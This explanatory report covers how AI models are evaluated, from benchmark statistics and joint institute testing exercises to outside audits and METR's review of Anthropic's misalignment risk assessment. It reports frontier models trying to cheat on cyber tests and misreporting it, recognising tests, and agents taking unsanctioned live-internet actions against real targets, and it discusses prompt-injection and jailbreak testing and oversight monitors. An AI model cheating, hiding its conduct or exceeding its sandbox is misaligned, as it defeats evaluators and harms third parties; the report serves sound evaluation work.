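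The Network's reliance on NIST's draft isn't surprising, because the February consensus already reflected much of the agency's work, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). But if NIST changes the draft before finishing it, some of the Network's references will be out of date.

### Stating the objective and defining what to measure

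Evaluators have to decide why they are testing before they choose any questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises useful advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, to ask who will use the result and which results would change what they do next. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital checks every letter. Testing whether the assistant handles medicines as well as the hospital's junior doctors do is worth paying for only if a good result would lead the hospital to drop that check.

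The evaluator then defines the measurement construct, the specific ability the test should measure. A usable definition would be that the model, given a doctor's notes, writes the correct drug, dose and frequency into the letter; "medical safety" is too vague. The evaluator should record that this definition doesn't cover whether the doctor prescribed the right drug. Notes that require converting units need a separate score, because otherwise arithmetic errors could be mistaken for reading errors.

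In its glossary, the Network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their plan and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to redefine the ability being tested after an awkward result.

### Choosing and inspecting a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a way of marking the answers. The Network advises evaluators to survey public benchmarks, record what each is said to measure, and read some of the items. In the invented hospital example, suppose the evaluator finds a public set of 1,000 case notes with the correct prescriptions attached.

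The benchmark could be unsuitable for several reasons. If the leading models all score 99%, it is saturated and can't distinguish between them. If one person wrote all 1,000 notes, the score may depend on that person's habits. Tidy, typed notes would also be a poor substitute for notes from a hospital where doctors abbreviate everything. A human score is useful for comparison. The benchmark's makers report that junior doctors got 88% right, but that figure is worth using only if enough doctors took the test.

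A program can easily check whether a letter contains "5 mg" but not whether the letter would frighten a patient, so evaluators may come to favour measuring what a program can mark. The Network therefore wants them to justify any decision to use automatic marking.

### Designing the protocol and eliciting performance

The protocol is the full set of test procedures, including prompt wording, settings and marking. The Network wants the marking to be the same for every model but allows prompts to differ. A prompt that suits one model can work poorly for another, whose low score would then show little about its ability.

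Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows the ability it is meant to measure. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists common techniques, such as prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it tools, or generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because if a poor prompt makes a model look unable to write malware, the developer may release it with too little protection.

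The settings to record include temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), reasoning effort, the company hosting the model and whether safety filters were on. Answers can vary even at temperature zero because of how the host groups requests. Limits on computing power matter too. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising them for AI agents changed the agents' measured ability and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving.

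To learn how a finished product performs today, the evaluator should use the vendor's own standing instructions. If the evaluator elicits better performance with a different prompt, the score won't apply to the assistant the hospital has unless the vendor ships that prompt.

### Splitting 1,000 items three ways

An evaluator who tries many prompts must not choose among them using the items that produce the reported score. The Network considers doing so one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the items into three sets. The 1,000 case notes could be split as follows.

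| Set | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers closely |
| Tuning | 795 | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 200 | Producing the reported score after tuning ends |

No item may appear in two sets, and the evaluator shouldn't look at the last 200 during tuning.

Suppose the evaluator ignores this and tries 20 prompts on the 200 evaluation items, and that each prompt would get 85% right over an endless supply of similar notes. On any particular 200 notes, chance shifts each score by a few points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average nearly 90%. In practice the prompts tend to fail on the same hard notes, so the best score rises less. If such notes accounted for half the variance, it would average about 88%. In both cases the gain is due to chance, and the same prompt would score about 85% on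 200 fresh notes.

As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for evaluation. A footnote adds that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more than the percentages, and this point deserves more attention than the rule. With 1,000 items and only a few prompts to compare, an evaluator could reasonably tune on 195 and report on 800, which would halve the uncertainty in the reported score compared with an 80/20 split.

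### How precise the score is

Suppose the model gets 170 of the 200 evaluation items right, or 85%. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of 200 items to another. Here it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 80% to 90%. The junior doctors' 88% lies inside this interval, so we can't tell from this test whether the model is worse than they are, and the hospital should keep its pharmacist.

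The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives a similar example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED). A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not mean that the rival is better. The warning is sensible, but overlapping intervals are a rough guide when both models answered the same questions. If a rival got 180 of the hospital's 200 notes right, the two intervals would overlap. But if those 180 included all 170 that the letter model got right, the rival would have been right on all ten notes where the two differed. If the models were equally good, one or the other would be right on all ten about 0.2% of the time.

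Another common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same note as separate notes. If the evaluator runs each of the 200 notes five times and puts 1,000 answers into the formula, the standard error shrinks to 1.1 points. But if the model makes the same mistakes every time, the extra runs add no information about how it would handle new notes. In its summary of NIST's AI 800-3 report of February 2026, Future Ethics lists three common faults in benchmark testing, one of which is using intervals that don't match the quantity measured. NIST proposes statistical models that account for each question's difficulty, and demonstrated them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks.

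How an evaluator combines repeated runs also changes what the score means. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft patient letters, and each draft has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others. At least one of three drafts will then be right 99.7% of the time, but all three will be right only 61% of the time. A patient receives one letter, so the hospital should look at the average share of drafts that are right. In a hacking test, "at least one success" may be the better measure, because an attacker can keep trying.

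An average doesn't show whether the errors are predictable, either. If a model always makes mistakes about insulin, a pharmacist can learn to check its answers on that subject, but random mistakes are harder to catch. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a March 2026 comment from Princeton on the draft, argues that accuracy alone isn't enough and urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

### Running the test and keeping the logs

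The Network recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a full one. Ready-made software such as AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot sends the questions, handles errors and keeps the logs, and is less likely to contain mistakes than code written for a single test. The evaluator should still number each version of the test, so that anyone can trace a score to the code that produced it.

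The logs should contain every input and output, the marking model's decisions, the model version, the host and all the settings. Each run also needs a debugging, tuning or final label. Without labels, an evaluator could run the final test six times and report the best result, and nobody reading the logs could tell. For the letter model, the logs should also include file hashes, since the full-size and compressed models are both version 2.3.

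Someone then has to read the transcripts, especially those from runs that failed or gave odd results. Keyword searches and AI scanners can help with large numbers of transcripts, provided people check a sample of the scanners' work.

### How tests go wrong

**Contaminated benchmarks.** A model trained on the test items can reproduce memorized answers. This may have happened with the thousands of Omni-MATH problems that ended up in other datasets. The three-way split doesn't prevent this, because the model may have been trained on all 1,000 notes. Suppose its training data included 50 of the 200 evaluation items, and it got all 50 right but only 80% of the other 150. It would score 170 out of 200, the same 85% as before.

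The usual sign that a model was trained on a benchmark is a lower score on similar, unpublished items. ISED suggests that benchmark makers withhold some items, and thinks the share may have to be large because developers can use the published ones to generate more training data. In July 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results, which cover few datasets and tasks. The hospital can also look for the benchmark among the training datasets in the vendor's bill of materials, though its absence there is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

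When a program can't check an answer, evaluators often have a second model grade it. The Network wants them to compare the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. The overall rate of agreement can mislead. If the pharmacist judges 90% of the letters good, a grader that passes every letter will agree with the pharmacist 90% of the time and never catch a bad one. The evaluator should therefore report how many of the bad letters the grader caught, using a sample with enough bad letters to make that figure meaningful.

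**Loopholes.** A model can get a high score without doing the task, for example by searching the web for the answer or finding a solution file left in the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model checked for cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less.

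These figures count attempts to cheat, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published scores. The true rates of attempted cheating could be higher, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed cases, although AISI had tested it against examples people had found by hand. Asking the models was a poor substitute for searching the transcripts, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

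In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to get around it that it set off a security alert. Evaluators should therefore confirm that each task has a solution before running it. The letter model has fewer opportunities to cheat, but the assistant searches a document database, so the evaluator should not store the answer key there.

**Models that recognise a test.** A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. These cues are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. This finding does not show that the agent behaved differently as a result. The Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being tested, but notes that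 a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mixing test notes into ordinary requests, as when checking an online service, could also make tests harder to recognise.

The company hosting a model may compress the weights, shorten the text it can read or misconfigure the chat template, and the model will do worse than it should. To detect this, the Network suggests checking that results on the exploratory set roughly match the developer's published scores. Five items are too few for this check. A model with a true accuracy of 85% gets at least four of five right 84% of the time, but one that has dropped to 70% still does so 53% of the time. The evaluator should instead use the 795 tuning items with the developer's own prompt. The standard error would then be about 1.3 points, so a drop of five points or more would usually stand out.

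### What the method can't show about safety

The Network left much out of its document, including most of the tests needed to support a safety claim. The hospital might want to verify any of the following.

| Claim about the assistant | Kind of test it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody can trick it into revealing another patient's records | Safeguard testing, in which testers attack the system |
| The version that sends letters by itself stays within its instructions | Agent evaluation |
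| It doesn't invent a dose when the notes leave one out | Propensity evaluation, which measures how a model tends to behave |
| Doctors write better letters with it than without it | Human uplift study, which compares people with and without the AI |

The 85% score shows that the model can usually extract a prescription from notes, but it supports none of these claims. A model with that ability might still invent a dose when the notes contain none, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a patient's email.

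When an ability is itself dangerous, a low capability score is reassuring, but low scores are hard to trust. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success establishes that the model can do at least that much, though the ability may not carry over to other settings. A failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right prompt. AISI's results on cheating cast doubt on successes too, since a model can appear to succeed by finding the answer somewhere. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can't make the same argument for a newer model that has it.

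Some guidance exists on the missing tests. For agents, the Network points to the NIST draft and to a protocol from METR, an independent evaluator. For uplift studies, it points to suggestions from the research organisation RAND. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced its own draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use for advanced AI.) In August, NIST (2026) released a draft framework for whole AI systems, as opposed to models. A hospital also needs to test the whole system, because even a perfect model will write a dangerous letter if the database gives it the wrong patient's record. The Network is due to give agents particular attention in its next round of work.

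### What a test report should disclose

The claim that a model "scores 85% on a medical benchmark" is nearly useless to a buyer. ISED asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflict of interest. A short report for the letter model could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the model writes the drug, dose and frequency into letters as accurately as junior doctors |
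| Model | Letter model 2.3, full-size weights, file hashes attached; vendor's standing instructions; safety filters on |
| Test items | 200 notes from a public set of 1,000; English only |
| Tuning | None on these 200; 12 settings compared on 795 other notes, log attached |
| Marking | A program compared the prescriptions; a pharmacist re-marked 50 letters and disagreed with one mark |
| Result | 170 of 200 correct (85%); 95% interval 80% to 90% |
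| Limits | The notes are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The test doesn't cover attacks, invented doses or letters sent without a doctor's approval. |
| Interests | The vendor paid for the test |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a related standard for developers' own evaluations. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the hospital's case, internal validity would mean that the 85% reflects the model's reading of the notes rather than a leaked answer key or a faulty grader. External validity would mean that the result also holds for the hospital's own notes. Reproducibility would mean that another tester with the same materials gets about the same score. Governments have begun to check this in joint exercises.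 The sample report gives some evidence about internal validity and makes it possible for others to reproduce the test. To show external validity, the evaluator would have to repeat the test on the hospital's notes.

ISED advises evaluators to leave out of public reports dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons, along with working methods for defeating a model's safeguards and enough test items to limit contamination. This makes the test harder for outsiders to reproduce, so ISED recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more detail under controls, and developers are told about the vulnerabilities they need to fix.

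### Keeping the test contained

On 28 July 2026, five days after AISI announced the Network's document, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's August 2026 incident report, they found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm. It was one of several such incidents in the industry. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two of its outside partners.

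AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Both choices were common among evaluators, and AISI made them to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

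AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes. Testers must now justify internet access, which was previously granted by default. Monitoring now runs during the test and can flag or block an action as it happens, whereas the July alert came afterwards from general security monitoring. Test designers must also assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the intended solution works. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most of its evaluations.

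The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include securing the monitors themselves, verifying containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government.

Tighter controls make tests less realistic, because an agent without internet access is a poorer stand-in for an attacker's agent. For many tests the loss of realism is small. The Network had already recommended switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, to stop models from looking up the answers. But its July document left the set-up of secure environments for agents to other guidance, so an evaluator who followed only that document would have had little help in preventing an incident like AISI's.

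An evaluator testing the version of the hospital assistant that sends letters by itself should use invented patients and a mail server that can't deliver mail outside the test. If the assistant tries to write to a real address, the evaluator should stop the run and include the attempt in the report.

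## Finding out whether different testers get the same result

Two evaluators can follow the same written method and still report different scores for the letter model, because no document specifies every detail. The Network's best-practice document calls for evaluators to record their settings, but finding out how much the remaining details matter requires a comparison between testers. Such comparisons are routine in other fields of measurement. The hospital's blood laboratory, for instance, probably takes part in an interlaboratory comparison, in which an organiser divides one batch of blood among many laboratories, each measures its share without seeing the others' results, and the organiser compares the answers.

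Comparing laboratories separates reproducibility, which is how closely different laboratories' results agree, from repeatability, which is how closely one laboratory's results agree when it measures the same thing again. If a laboratory's own results vary by 1% but are 6% away from everyone else's, it is probably doing something differently. Testers of an open-weight model can check hashes to confirm that they all have exact copies of the weights, whereas blood samples can spoil in the post. Any disagreement between the testers must therefore come from chance or from how they ran the test.

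### When 85% and 80% disagree

Suppose a second evaluator uses its own 200 case notes to test the letter model, which gets 160 right (80%), compared with 85% in the first evaluation. The standard error of the difference, which combines the uncertainty in both scores, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The 5-point gap is only 1.3 times the standard error, and two testers using identical methods would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time.

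The 95% interval for the true gap between the two results runs from about −2 to +12 points. It includes zero, so the results don't clearly disagree. But a 12-point gap would matter a great deal to the hospital, so they haven't been shown to agree either.

Each evaluator would need about 900 notes for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. With about 440 notes each, the observed gap would have to be at least five points to count as clear, and if the true gap is five points, the observed one will be smaller about half the time.

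Testers need far fewer notes if they both use the same ones. Suppose both test the same 200 notes and get different results on 18, with the first alone right on 14 and the second alone right on four. The scores are still 85% and 80%, but the hard notes now affect both testers equally. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. About 280 shared notes would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference as 900 separate ones. This reduction depends on the testers getting the same result on most notes. If they differed on 50, split 30 to 20, the difference could still reasonably be due to chance.

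Shared notes also let the evaluators read the 18 disputed answers and look for the cause. Each evaluator should first rerun its own test to check whether its answers change that much between runs.

### Three institutes test one model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (later renamed), describes the Network's first joint exercise. In this pilot, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All three used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

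| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

(The F1 score combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.)

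On GSM8K, the first results were up to 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, the American and Singaporean scores were 0.2 points apart. These two teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps partly because the British team used different examples.

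The corrected scores are weaker evidence of reproducibility than they look, because a team is more likely to search for bugs when its score is low than when it matches the others. The first-round gap is a better guide to how much competent testers' scores can differ on a routine benchmark when they work separately.

The SQuAD2.0 gap was larger, at 9.4 points. The teams had created it on purpose by writing different prompts for the same model, so it was a difference in method. A gap that large could put the letter model well below the junior doctors' 88% or slightly above it.

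The American team also ran a test in 14 languages, which no other team did. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written all its examples of reasoning in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages, with human and AI graders

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU took part. Singapore put up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (Vij, Chua et al., 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or finding private information, and others were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. A third AI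 model graded the responses, and then speakers of each language graded them again.

Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Most languages did slightly worse than English, though all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The exception was privacy, where English did worse than the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Safeguards against trick prompts were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably.

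Some of these differences came from the method. When a prompt got different verdicts in English and another language, the responses really did differ more than 80% of the time, so the graders could account for up to a fifth of the cases. Translation can also cause real differences between responses. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". In Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its score is little evidence of how safely it writes Cantonese. The graders also judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and a T. S. Eliot poem in one of the copyright prompts was already in the public domain in Canada.

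The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In these disagreements, it had often accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the Japanese team's 800 responses to one set of prompts, the AI grader never rejected a response the human graders accepted, but it rejected only 52 of the 111 they found unacceptable.

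The human grades weren't a fixed standard, either. South Korea's four graders sometimes disagreed sharply, and one changed their mind on a second reading. Japan's graders could see the AI's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The French figures differ within the report. The summary gives 8.3% disagreement, while the French chapter gives 97% agreement on acceptability. The 8.3% may include disputes over whether a response counted as a refusal.

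For most languages, Singapore ran the models and the other institutes graded the output, so the exercise compares graders more than laboratories. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. This was the closest the exercise came to testing reproducibility, but the main text doesn't compare their scores with Singapore's. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, judged the results consistent enough, and used a single run for the analysis.

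In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tests, with ten attempts at each item. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

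### Agents that can use tools

The same institutes took part in a third exercise, on AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results that July. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would find a malicious instruction in a file or could do damage by being careless.

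| Measure | Average across languages | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, Model A | 46% | 33–57% |
| Tasks passed, Model B | 23% | 14–35% |
| Disagreement with human graders, AI grader C | not given | 15–36% |
| Disagreement with human graders, AI grader D | not given | 23–41% |

The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. AI and human grades differed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

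The pass rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety because they also depend on competence. An agent that couldn't use the tools failed a harmless task just as a careless one did, and such breakdowns were common, at about 30% in English. Incompetence could also raise a score. Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information, but the Canadian team concluded from the transcripts that the agent often failed to carry out the malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

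With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so most gaps between languages with adjacent scores could be due to chance. The way results are analysed can also change a score. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, perhaps because the teams differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could score.

The cybersecurity part came closer to a comparison between laboratories. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode, with ten attempts at each. They began with a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. The main results are pooled, so they don't show how closely the three baselines agreed.

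The InterCode results show why one attempt per task is too few. One model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 57%. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Raising the temperature lowered one model's performance, though the detailed analysis and the summary differ on which one. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process made almost no difference.

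The instructions for one InterCode task referred agents to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". The mistake caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Three institutes that all ran this task would have agreed with each other and still underestimated the model, so agreement between testers doesn't show that a score is right.

### Joint tests by the UK and the US

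The British and American institutes also test models together outside these exercises. AISI lists a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The most recent example is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. (CAISI was the American institute's name at the time.)

Kimi K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes published a single set of figures, so readers can't tell whether both ran every test and got the same results or whether they divided the tests between them.

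Repeating the tests would have been useful, because some results come from only a few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even if the true rate were 10%, a second institute making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The two institutes could then reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can take over a small company's network.

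### How much the exercises establish

The pilot is the best evidence on reproducibility because it compared scores from separate institutes. It shows that differences in method can move a score by five to nine points even when testers use the same model and questions. But it covered only three institutes, one model and two shared benchmarks, and the Network acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. All three exercises also predate the best-practice document, so they can't show whether testers who follow it agree more closely.

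The exercises also don't show a trend over time. The best pass rates for agents were lower than the pass rate for the worst category in the multilingual exercise, but the models, the tasks and the definition of a pass had all changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. That is plausible, but a proper test would give the same models comparable tasks with and without tools.

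Many countries can take part in an evaluation without independently confirming its results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that in the multilingual exercise Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration", which seems harsh for an exercise meant to develop methods. Still, Kenya's contribution doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same Kiswahili scores as Singapore.

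A stricter comparison would borrow more from the blood laboratories. An organiser would send every institute the same weights and test items, with hashes, and ask each to run the full test at least three times. The institutes would submit their scores and logs before seeing anyone else's, and only then look for bugs. They would repeat the comparison on fresh items to check whether the fixes worked. The organiser could also secretly send some institutes a slightly damaged model, such as a badly compressed copy, to see whether their tests detect the difference.

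## Having an outsider confirm the developer's claims

The institutes in the joint exercises could check each other's work because they all had access to the same models. Other claims, such as the vendor's promise not to train on the hospital's letters, depend on evidence that only the developer holds. Outsiders also can't see what an AI company's unreleased models do on its own computers. To have such claims confirmed, the developer has to give an outsider access, and it usually also decides who gets that access, what they see and what they may publish.

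### Four kinds of check

Companies use "independently tested", "audited" and "certified" loosely, but the jobs behind the words differ.

| Check | Who does it | What they may see | Criteria | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | An outside tester, such as METR | Anything from the public product to internal documents | A defined question about the model or its risks | What the model did, or how large a risk seems |
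| Audit | An independent firm or body | Records, systems and staff | A law, a contract or the developer's own published rules | Whether the developer complied, and where it fell short |
| Certification | A certification body | Policies, interviews, samples of records | A published standard | That the organisation or product meets the standard |
| Internal audit | The company's own auditors or contractors, who report to its board | In principle, everything | A plan the board has approved | Whether the company's controls work |

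Internal audit is routine in banks and listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should consider it too, because internal auditors can see more than most outsiders and can keep checking all year. But internal auditors work for the company, and the public rarely sees their findings. The researchers found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers go beyond particular models and IT security to cover how the company is run.

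The hospital's vendor could pass an evaluation that confirms the letter model's 85% score but fail an audit that finds the hospital's letters in the training folder.

### Agreeing on the terms

The developer and the outside assessor first agree on what the assessment will cover. Gomez and colleagues distinguish checks of the model, of the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and of governance, such as who can stop a release. Findings about the model cost the most to produce and go out of date fastest, while findings about governance stay valid longest. A narrow assessment exposes few of the developer's secrets, but the developer can easily claim that it confirmed more than it did.

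Next comes access, which largely determines what an outsider can find out.

| Access | What it adds | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The outsider can test the model as customers use it | Small |
| Deeper model access, such as a version without safety filters | Shows what the model could do if someone defeated the filters | Someone could steal or misuse an unprotected model |
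| Internal documents | Show the developer's own evidence and reasoning | Trade secrets could leak |
| Staff and internal systems | Let the outsider ask about things nobody wrote down, and check the logs | A thief with the outsider's login is inside the company |

METR has worked at several of these levels with Anthropic. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly through the API. The model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR couldn't use them to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

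For its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to over two dozen questions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on interviews with staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

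An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors tiered or time-limited access, or having them work in a closed "clean room". These measures all reduce the risk of a leak, but an outsider who works only on the developer's machines has to trust what those machines display.

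Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A stricter rule could also exclude people with friends or former colleagues there, but the field is so small that this would exclude many of the people who know most about it. Payment also affects independence, because an evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to want to be invited back. Unpaid evaluators have no fee to lose, but they need donors.

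Finally, the terms on confidentiality and publication determine how much of the work anyone else can judge. If the developer can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it stopped. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up this veto under the October terms. Anthropic can still require redactions, which can be severe. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

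That table is a sensible compromise, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. They had to rely on it much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

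In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models between February and July. One section covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. It argued that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that if a model were misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the cases it considered. Anthropic also listed reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often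 than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before the new access terms, so Anthropic still had the right to veto or redact it, though it did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

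METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

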